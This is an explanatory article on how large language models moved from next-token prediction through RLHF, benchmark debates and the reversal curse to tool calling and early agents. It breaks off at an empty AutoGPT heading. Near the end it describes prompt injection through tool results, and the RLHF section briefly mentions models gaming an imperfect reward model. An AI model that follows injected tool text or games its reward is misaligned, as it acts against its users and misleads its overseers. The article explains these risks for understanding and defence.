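# How large language models changed from 2023 to 2026: from predicting text to agents that use tools

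## What a language model does, and why it was called autocomplete

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and it writes by extending whatever text it receives, one small piece at a time. Most people first used such a model through ChatGPT, the chat program that OpenAI released in November 2022, and many of them soon called it autocomplete, after the phone-keyboard feature that suggests the next word. By late 2026 the strongest models also operate software tools, write and test programs, and finish some tasks that take a skilled person days. Whether "autocomplete" was ever an accurate description depends on what the models compute, how developers train them, and what people meant by the word, which varied from person to person.

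### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces this idea to Claude Shannon's work on the statistics of language in 1948 and 1951. Earlier language models mostly counted which words tended to follow the previous few. A large language model uses a neural network instead, which can take thousands of earlier tokens into account.

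Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training uses text that already exists, so the true next token is always available as the right answer. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. A probability near one costs almost nothing and a probability near zero costs a lot. Take the sentence "The kettle is hot." and some invented probabilities from a half-trained model, starting after "The":

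| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The kettle | is | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| The kettle is | hot | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The kettle is hot | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The model gives this continuation a probability of 0.00003, and its average loss per token is 2.60. Two thirds of the total loss comes from "kettle", which nobody could have guessed from "The". Real text always contains words like this, so the loss on it never reaches zero. An optimisation procedure then shifts the network's parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters. If the shift raises the probability of "hot" from 0.20 to 0.25, the loss on that token falls from 1.61 to 1.39, and the probabilities of the other possible tokens fall by a total of 0.05. Training repeats this over hundreds of billions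 of tokens or more. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes an almost law-like relationship between the loss and the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computing power used.

To generate text, a program runs the trained model in a loop. After "The kettle is", the model might give "boiling" a probability of 0.35, "hot" 0.20, "on" 0.15 and "empty" 0.05, and spread the remaining 0.25 over all other tokens. The program draws one token at random in these proportions, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a different answer each time.

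In training, the model always predicts from the true preceding text, whereas in generation it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Both are usually called "next-token prediction", and this difference causes a lot of confusion.

### From base model to assistant

A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues documents, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, correctly continued with "George W. Bush", then went on to the governor of Florida, some dated news items, what looks like part of a search page, and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same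 base model further, answered the same words as a question. In two sentences, it said that Bush was the president and gave the dates of his two terms.

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model to make it follow instructions rather than just continue text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the standard early method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They objected that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token of a web page, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, and OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT.

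The researchers first had about 40 contractors write good responses to prompts, then trained GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts and responses using the ordinary next-token loss. After this step, the model still predicted text, but it now predicted what a careful contractor would write.

Next came human preferences. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had produced. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its loss is

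$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 2 amounts to a forecast that a contractor will prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model was learning from a noisy signal.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote a complete answer to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise was, on average over prompts and answers,

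$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after training on the example answers. The second term penalises the model for drifting from that earlier version, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model optimised hard against it can find answers that score well but that people dislike. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary next-token training, because scores on several public language tests dropped without it. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

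Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so part of the gap came from not showing GPT-3 what sort of document to continue. On tasks where the answer should have used only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT still sometimes ignored instructions and invented facts.

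RLHF changes what training optimises but leaves the generation loop unchanged. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) compares the two objectives, which are the log loss on an existing sequence and the expected reward of a sequence the model generates itself. Lambert explains that training on examples updates the model token by token, while RLHF judges a whole response as better or worse than another without supplying the correct one. After such training, the 0.20 on "hot" is closer to a policy, a rule for how often to output the word if the answer is to score well, and is no longer an estimate of how often people write "hot" in that position.

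A person who said in 2023 that ChatGPT "predicts the most likely next word" was roughly right about how it generated text but only partly right about how it was trained. How much the difference mattered at the time is debatable. LIMA, a 2023 paper, proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and ability as a base model, and that the later stages mostly select a style. Lambert considers this wrong, mainly because of the much heavier reinforcement learning that came later. LIMA's view was plausible for the models of 2022, which were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens before post-training and tens of thousands of prompts during it.

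### What the critics wrote, 2021 to 2023

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined the lasting phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper covers energy costs, biases in web text, and datasets too large for anyone to document. Its best-known passage defines a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that the training data contains only the forms. People who talk to each other have intentions and keep track of what the other person knows. A model's training included neither, so in their view readers supply the coherence of its output. They also cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from language-understanding tests, which showed how much the models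 had relied on those clues.

The paper predates InstructGPT, and its definition covers systems trained to predict strings, so it fits base models exactly but ChatGPT less clearly. A footnote suggests a reply to this objection. Steering a model's output towards a style or topic does not give it communicative intent, and one way to tell the difference is to ask whether anyone is accountable for the truth of the output.

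In *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed with Bender that GPT-3 had no idea how the world works, but thought she put too much weight on chance, because random typing would never produce page after page of fluent prose. He called GPT-3 "the king of pastiche", a glorified cut and paste that paraphrases each piece. The pieces come from people who were talking about real things, so the result sounds plausible. But the process loses what Marcus called bindings, the links between particular things and their particular properties. In GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, a 2023 podcast, he called the models "auto complete on steroids" and gave the example of a system that reported Elon Musk's death in a car crash in 2018. Other people had died in Teslas and Musk ran Tesla, so the words went together. In Scientific American's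 *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, adapted from a December 2022 essay, *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, Marcus described these systems as models of word sequences, "not models of how the world works".

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared language models to a faulty photocopier. In 2013 a German company found that its Xerox machine was changing the numbers on a floor plan. Three rooms of different sizes were all labelled 14.13 square metres, because the machine saved space by storing one copy of any patches that looked alike. Chiang proposed that a language model compresses the web in a similar way, keeping the gist, discarding the exact words, and filling the gaps with plausible guesses. On this view, such heavy compression should be expected to produce invented facts.

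Unlike most of these texts, Chiang's essay offers a test. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. GPT-3 had not worked out those rules. It was nearly always right when adding and subtracting two-digit numbers but only about 10% of the time with five-digit numbers, and its errors suggested that it was not carrying the one. Chiang also said he would give up the compression analogy if models produced text good enough to train new models on.

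Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) went furthest in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. They contrasted the human mind with "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" and said such programs had "ineradicable defects". They based their case on the difference between prediction and explanation. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity, and so involves what could and could not happen. They argued that machine learning only describes and predicts, and that it learns impossible languages as easily as possible ones. They also said a program "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as saying that John refuses to talk to people, but they did not report testing this.

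By February 2023, people often called language models "autocomplete". That month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *Should GPT exist?* listed "stochastic parrot" and "glorified autocomplete" among the common complaints about GPT.

### Three readings of the claim

O’Neill and Connor (2023), in *Amplifying Limitations, Harms and Risks of Large Language Models*, show how easily the word does several jobs at once. They call ChatGPT a complex "auto-complete" tool and describe the sampling loop, accurately. Within the same paragraph they add that a language model never makes a next-word prediction it has not seen in its training data, and that a truly intelligent system would choose words by logical deduction. The point about training data is wrong if it means that models cannot produce new continuations: as Chiang noted, most of GPT-3's correct sums appear nowhere on the web.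 (They did allow that better models, or extra layers around them, might one day bring understanding.)

At least three claims are in play here:

- **The training reading:** developers train the model to predict text, and it produces text one token at a time.
- **The inner-workings reading:** inside the model there are only statistics about words, with no representation of what the words refer to and no general procedure for, say, adding numbers.
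- **The limits reading:** systems of this kind will never be able to do certain things, such as reason or explain, however large they get.

The training reading is true of base models, and of chat assistants with the qualification about RLHF. It does not establish the inner-workings reading, because the loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, not on how it computed them. In Chiang's example of sums, one network could store a table of the sums it had met, while another could add the digits and carry the one. Their losses might be identical on sums from the training text, but only the second would do well on new ones. Training on enough varied arithmetic therefore makes a network somewhat more likely to learn the real procedure, but does not guarantee it, as GPT-3 showed. Finding out which method a network uses requires testing it on new cases or examining its internal activity,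 as researchers have since done for some models.

Training a model to predict the next token does not by itself imply a limit on what it can do. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* cites a 2023 theorem by Malach that next-token predictors can approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently. The theorem concerns what such a model could represent, and training may still fail to find it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives an example of this failure. The model must find a route through a diagram in which several paths fan out from a start and only one reaches the goal. During training it sees the correct earlier steps, so it can get every later step right by following the path it is already on. It never learns to choose the first step, which is the only hard one, so it fails even on new examples of the kind it trained on. This supports the case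 for a limit, but the failure comes from showing the model the correct steps during training, and the paper has preliminary evidence that hiding them can fix it.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models are next-token predictors but denies that the original training objective caps what a deployed product can do. When a model runs in a loop with tools, its predicted tokens become actions whose results feed into the next prediction, so the system changes even though the predictor does not. People who say that models "just" predict the next token need not believe that this limits what models can do. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues against the word "just" and quotes Murray Shanahan as its leading defender, but Shanahan's own position is that, with a good enough model, a great many tasks that demand intelligence in humans reduce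 to next-token prediction.

Each of the main critics added a premise to the training reading: that meaning cannot come from form (Bender and colleagues), that networks lose track of which property belongs to what (Marcus), that prediction never amounts to explanation (Chomsky and colleagues), or that the model has kept only a blurred copy (Chiang). Their arguments depend mostly on these premises, some of which are easier to test than others. Anyone can give a later model five-digit sums or the sentence about stubborn John. Marcus said on the podcast that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would keep making things up unless they involved some radical new machinery. That can also be checked, though people could disagree about what counts as radical. The premise about meaning is much harder to test, because for Bender and colleagues a model that does well on a test of understanding may only show that the test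 was poor.

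## 2023: what GPT-4 could and could not do

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was the strongest language model available that year. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a model trained to predict the next token and then post-trained with human feedback, but did not disclose its size or training data. Most of the report consisted of test scores. OpenAI gave exams written for people to both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and estimated where each would have ranked among human test-takers.

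| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | about 10th | about 90th |
| LSAT (US law school admission) | about 40th | about 88th |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | about 25th | about 80th |
| GRE Writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

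GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were large but uneven. On MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. On HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions and a program tests them, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%.

OpenAI had forecast part of this. Its engineers trained a series of much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their losses:

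$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training and $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as $C$ grows. The constant $c$ is the part of the loss that more computing power can't remove. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was outside the training data. The engineers also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, using runs with at most a thousandth of its computing power. But the loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so nobody could use the forecast to determine which exams GPT-4 would pass, and OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

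The bar-exam percentile became the best-known number in the report, but it was probably too high, though the reported score was a pass either way. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned the essay grading and the comparison group. The 90th percentile was based on people who took the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 69th percentile among July test-takers and about the 62nd among first-time takers, or the 42nd on the essays alone. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected the lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

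### Had the model already seen the test?

Exams and benchmarks circulate on the web, often with their answers, so copies can end up in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. The model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out.

OpenAI looked for contamination by matching text. A program removed spaces and symbols from each test question, picked three random stretches of 50 characters and searched the training data for them. If any appeared, the question counted as contaminated, and OpenAI recalculated the score without it. The search found no matches for the bar exam. A quarter of the HumanEval tasks matched, but leaving them out lowered GPT-4's score only slightly, to 65.6%. OpenAI acknowledged that the method misses lightly reworded questions and can match a stock phrase by accident. Outsiders could not repeat the check because they lacked the training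 data and, as *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) pointed out, OpenAI's exam data.

Outsiders can check for memorised answers by using a test that is newer than the training data. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) used an Indian engineering entrance exam from June 2023. GPT-4 earned 49 of the 229 marks available on the questions without images. The exam is very hard, and a similar score on the whole paper would have put GPT-4 somewhere between the 80th and 90th percentile of applicants. GPT-4 also scored 24 out of 40, about the same as the average student, on the university algorithms exam in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*. So memorised answers don't explain most of GPT-4's exam results, although these two tests are small.

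Neither method deals with questions that are new but resemble thousands in the training data. A model might have learned a routine that works only on questions of that kind.

### Odd tasks and altered tasks

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research invented strange tasks to test whether an early version of GPT-4 could do more than complete familiar passages. Among other things, the model wrote code that drew a recognisable unicorn, although it had been trained only on text. They argued that its abilities went well beyond completing familiar passages, and were broad enough that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence. However, the tests were informal, with examples chosen by the researchers and no fixed scoring for many of them. The public never had access to that early version, so other people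 could try the same prompts but not on the same model.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran a more controlled test. They took 11 tasks that models did well and changed one assumption in each, keeping the reasoning as similar as they could. A model that has learned a general procedure should score about the same on both versions. In one task, GPT-4 had to write code that drew an ordinary object. The drawing was recognisable 86% of the time, but only about half the time when the object had to be upside down or turned on its side. For objects with a natural way up, such as a house, its score fell from 93% to 21% when the drawing had to be turned by 90 degrees.

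Addition is the clearest example of the design. People normally write numbers in base 10, but the same method of adding and carrying works in any base. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because seven plus five is one nine, which is carried, with three left over. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 which base to use and asked it to add two-digit numbers step by step. To check that it understood the instruction, they separately asked it for the number that follows a given number in that base.

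| Base | Next number correct | Sums correct, no examples | Sums correct, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 60% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 39% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 11 | 91% | 57% | 87% |
| 16 | 100% | 74% | 89% |

GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This seems to reflect how often each base appears in training text. Accuracy also fell when other familiar conventions changed. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 74% of Python programs, but only 25% when told that lists were numbered from one rather than zero. Its accuracy at judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 88% to 54% when the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, and guessing would have given 50%.

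Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that GPT-4 was doing some of each. They emphasise the gap that remains after 16 examples, but the improvement seems just as informative. A system that had only memorised base-10 sums could not go from 39% to 88% in base 9 after reading a few examples. GPT-4 apparently had much of the general method but often failed to use it. This counts against the view that GPT-4 was "autocomplete" in its inner workings, with only word statistics and no general procedures. It counts equally against taking GPT-4's ordinary scores at face value.

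### Long multiplication and the build-up of errors

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied problems that take many small steps, each depending on earlier ones. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer.

The researchers then tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3 (training it further on examples of this one task) with about 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. They got the same result when they trained it on written-out working, and when they continued training long after its accuracy had levelled off. This longer training cost $50,000 for the plain answers and $40,000 for the worked ones.

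Models often got the first and last digits of a product right and the middle digits wrong. The last digit of 347 × 682 depends only on 7 × 2, and the first digits depend mostly on the first digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn to predict both without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues proposed that models match pieces of a problem to pieces of computation they have already seen, then combine the results.

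They added a theoretical argument that errors accumulate. In its simplest form, if a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and one mistake makes the answer wrong, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. They suggested that such models might therefore be inherently limited on long problems. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that $p$ stays fixed and that the model never notices and corrects a mistake. Planning has since been a good test of those assumptions.

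### Planning with blocks

Blocksworld is an old planning exercise in which the solver must list the moves that turn piles of blocks on a table into a given arrangement. Only one block can be moved at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 such problems, each with three to five blocks, and used a program to check the plans. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34%. Of 50 people who each tried one of the problems, 39 (78%) succeeded.

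Valmeekam and colleagues then disguised the problems by changing the names but not the rules, so "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". Without a worked example, GPT-4 had solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems. It solved only one of the disguised ones, and none when random strings replaced the names. Changing the names makes no difference to a conventional planning program, so the researchers concluded that GPT-4 was matching patterns rather than reasoning. They tested people only on the ordinary version, so it is unclear how much the disguise would have hurt human performance. When GPT-4 received the checking program's report of each error and could revise its plan, it solved 41 of 50 ordinary problems that it had previously failed, but only 5 of 50 disguised ones.

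This weakness has largely disappeared. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools, checked every plan with a program, and repeated each problem with random strings in place of names. A later revision added models from 2026.

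| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, released in 2025, still failed every disguised problem. The models that did well were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Corrêa and colleagues think this training probably explains GPT-5's large improvement.

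The newer models sometimes recognised a domain despite the disguise. Gemini exposes its intermediate steps, which show that Gemini 3.1 Pro identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. In the four it never recognised, it lost only seven of the 141 problems it had solved with ordinary names. Conventional planners still outperform the language models in some domains, and they typically need seconds on one processor, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips.

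In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro until it failed. They point out that Blocksworld has the same structure as the diagram of paths fanning out from a start, on which small models trained by next-token prediction never learned to choose the first step. In their main test, the model had to collect one block from each of many towers and build a new tower from them. It found shortest possible plans for problems with over 100 blocks to collect. When the researchers rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, it began to fail occasionally at about 90 blocks and consistently beyond 150. They describe its successful plans as exactly optimal, which is hard to reconcile with their totals for the main test, where the model solved 58% of problems and found optimal plans for 21%. When each tower held two of the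 wanted blocks, it solved 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% too long.

These results are strong evidence against the strong version of the argument about accumulating errors. Corrêa and colleagues record several valid plans of more than 200 steps and one, by GPT-5, of 1,729. If errors were independent and never corrected, a model would have to make fewer than one error per 2,400 steps to have an even chance of getting a plan that long right. Either errors became that rare or the models corrected them while working. A weaker version of the argument still holds, since Gemini 3 Pro also becomes unreliable on large enough problems, though this now happens at around a hundred blocks rather than a handful. These results don't directly retest multiplication or base-9 addition, but both of those failures supposedly came from general habits of losing track over many steps and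 relying on familiar surface forms, and both habits have become much weaker in planning.

### Facts that work in one direction

The fourth failure has lasted longer. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When the training sentence gave the description first, as in this example, the model could name the person from the description 97% of the time. When the sentence gave the name first, it did so 0% of the time, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, paraphrases and extra examples of facts stated in both orders did not help.

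"The Reversal Curse" also found signs of this problem in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had correctly named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This second experiment is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which facts the training data contained or in which order, and post-training may have made GPT-4 less likely to answer questions about private individuals.

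GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was in its prompt, so it could make the inference. The problem lies in what training stores, and it follows quite directly from the next-token loss. Training on a sentence that begins with a name and ends with a description rewards the model for predicting the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network. After training on facts in only one direction, the network does not favor the right answer over wrong ones in the other direction.

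*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. Its remedy was to train on each text a second time with the order reversed but names left intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise found that accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical once a model had trained on both orders.

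Developers can reduce this failure, and a model avoids it altogether when it looks a fact up and reads it in its prompt, but the underlying problem seems to remain. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined the internal activity of models trained with objectives that allow reversal and found little evidence of a single representation of each fact that works in both directions. The models appeared to store "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries, and they learned the second only when training explicitly required them to predict A.

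## 2023: connecting models to tools, and the first agents

GPT-4 could not reliably multiply long numbers, and if its training text said "A is B", it often failed to recall that B is A. A calculator solves the first problem, and a search engine gets around the second by putting the fact into the prompt. A language model can only output tokens, but it can write out the calculation it needs and leave another program to do the arithmetic. Researchers turned this idea into working methods in 2022 and 2023, and by spring 2023 hobbyists were using it to run GPT-4 with very little supervision.

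### What happens in a tool call

A tool call is model output in a fixed format that tells a program to carry out an operation and return the result to the model as text or an image. The developer puts a description of each tool into the model's context, which is the text the model receives as input. The model extends that text as usual. When the program running the model detects a tool call in the output, it pauses generation and runs an ordinary piece of software with the inputs the model wrote. It then appends the result to the context and runs the model again.

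Suppose a user asks how many people per square kilometre live in Eastmere, an invented town. The developer has supplied one tool that returns the opening of an encyclopedia article and another that does arithmetic.

| Step | Source of the text | Text added to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's program | Descriptions of `lookup` and `calculate`, then the user's question |
| 2 | Language model | `{"tool": "lookup", "title": "Eastmere"}` |
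| 3 | Encyclopedia | Eastmere is a town of 48,360 people. It covers 31.2 square kilometres. |
| 4 | Language model | `{"tool": "calculate", "expression": "48360 / 31.2"}` |
| 5 | Calculator | 1550 |
| 6 | Language model | Eastmere has 1,550 people per square kilometre. |

The model ran three times here, each time generating text one token after another, as in the kettle example. It only had to copy two numbers into the right places, which is much easier than doing the division itself. Once "1550" was in its context, that number became a very likely continuation.

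An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing another action until it stops. The Eastmere example is a very small agent, because the model needed the result of the first call to write the second. The scaffold is the software that runs the loop and supplies the tools, instructions and memory.

The model keeps no memory between runs, so a simple scaffold sends it the whole history every time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 20,000 tokens on the twentieth run and 210,000 over all twenty. In early 2023, the standard version of GPT-3.5 had a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of about 4,000 tokens, so on a long task the scaffold soon had to drop or summarise part of the history.

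### Three ways to get a model to use tools

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) guided PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, using only examples in the prompt, without changing its parameters. For questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, they gave the model six worked examples. In each one, a person had written the thoughts, actions and observations that led to the answer. The model could search for an article and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

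A thought is text that no program executes. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible pieces of language, ReAct enlarges the model's options to

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}=\mathcal{A}\cup\mathcal{L}$$

Writing a thought adds to the context from which the model predicts its next action, but changes nothing outside the model. In its thoughts, the model typically split a question into parts, picked out the useful sentence from a search result, or proposed a different search after one had failed.

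The ReAct paper compared its prompt with versions that left out the actions, the thoughts or both. The comparison used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from multiple passages, and FEVER, in which the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Thoughts only | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Thoughts only, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4% | 60.4% |
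| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, with the majority vote as fallback | 35.1% | 62.0% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct alone did slightly worse than a direct answer, even though it could search Wikipedia. The kinds of mistakes changed more than the accuracy did. The researchers read 50 wrong answers from ReAct and 50 from a method in which the model only wrote thoughts. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with thoughts alone, but none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for thoughts alone. These errors included cases, which were frequent, where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, a search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering. The search tool was deliberately weak, which explains some of these failures.

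The method looked stronger in simulated environments. In a text game about household chores and in an online shop, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively, with only one or two examples in the prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that alternating thoughts with actions produced the gain. In its experiments on the household game, success depended mainly on how closely the examples resembled the task, and small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, hurt performance. This weakens the case for ReAct as a way to improve a model's planning, but developers still use its basic loop. The agents in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which operate desktop programs and websites, run in what their developers call a ReAct-style loop.

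Prompt examples take up space in the context, and a model may copy them badly. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained tool use into the model instead. Their method needed only a handful of examples for each of five kinds of tool: a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Given these examples, the model went through ordinary text and inserted calls wherever they might be useful. A program executed the calls, and the researchers kept those that made the text that followed easier to predict:

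$$\min(L_{\text{no call}},\,L_{\text{call only}})-L_{\text{call and result}}\ \ge\ \tau$$

Each $L$ is the next-token loss on the words after the call, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The comparison includes the call without its result, so that a call doesn't count as useful merely because its own text helps predict the words that follow.

For example, in the sentence "The shop sold 340 of its 800 lamps, or 42.5%," the model might give the final figure a probability of 0.02 without help, which is a loss of 3.91. If a calculator call before the figure returns 0.425, the probability might rise to 0.60 and the loss fall to 0.51. The call stays in the text because it reduces the loss by 3.40. A calendar call in the same place would not reduce the loss, so the filter would discard it. The researchers then trained the model on the annotated text with the ordinary next-token loss.

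This method is appealing because no person has to decide which calls are useful. Schick and colleagues found that the model was often competitive with much larger ones and was no worse at ordinary language modelling. But the filter keeps only calls that help to predict text somebody has already written, which suits calculators and reference works better than tools for sending an email or editing a file. The model also labelled the calls for each tool separately, so its training text had no examples of one call using the result of another, as the calculation uses the result of the lookup in the Eastmere example.

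Tool use became practical for most developers on 13 June 2023, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Developers describe each function in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the names and types of its inputs. OpenAI had fine-tuned the models to recognise when a request needed one of these functions and to respond with matching inputs in JSON, a data format that nearly any program can read. For "What's the weather like in Boston?", the model might call a function named `get_current_weather` with Boston as the location and Fahrenheit as the unit. The developer's code then runs the function and returns the result to the model. In his blog post *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*, the programmer Simon Willison described the feature as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern.

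In the same announcement, OpenAI warned of a demonstrated risk that text returned by a tool could make the model do things the user never asked for. It advised developers to use trusted tools and to require the user's confirmation before an agent sent an email, posted online or bought something. The weakness exists because a web page that a tool fetches enters the same context as the user's request, and the generation loop has no separate channel for instructions.

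ReAct changes only the prompt, while Toolformer and function calling also change the model's parameters through further training. None of these methods changes the generation loop. The first agents therefore still produced text one token at a time, but some of that text now operated other software, so this description became less and less informative about what they could do.

### AutoGPT

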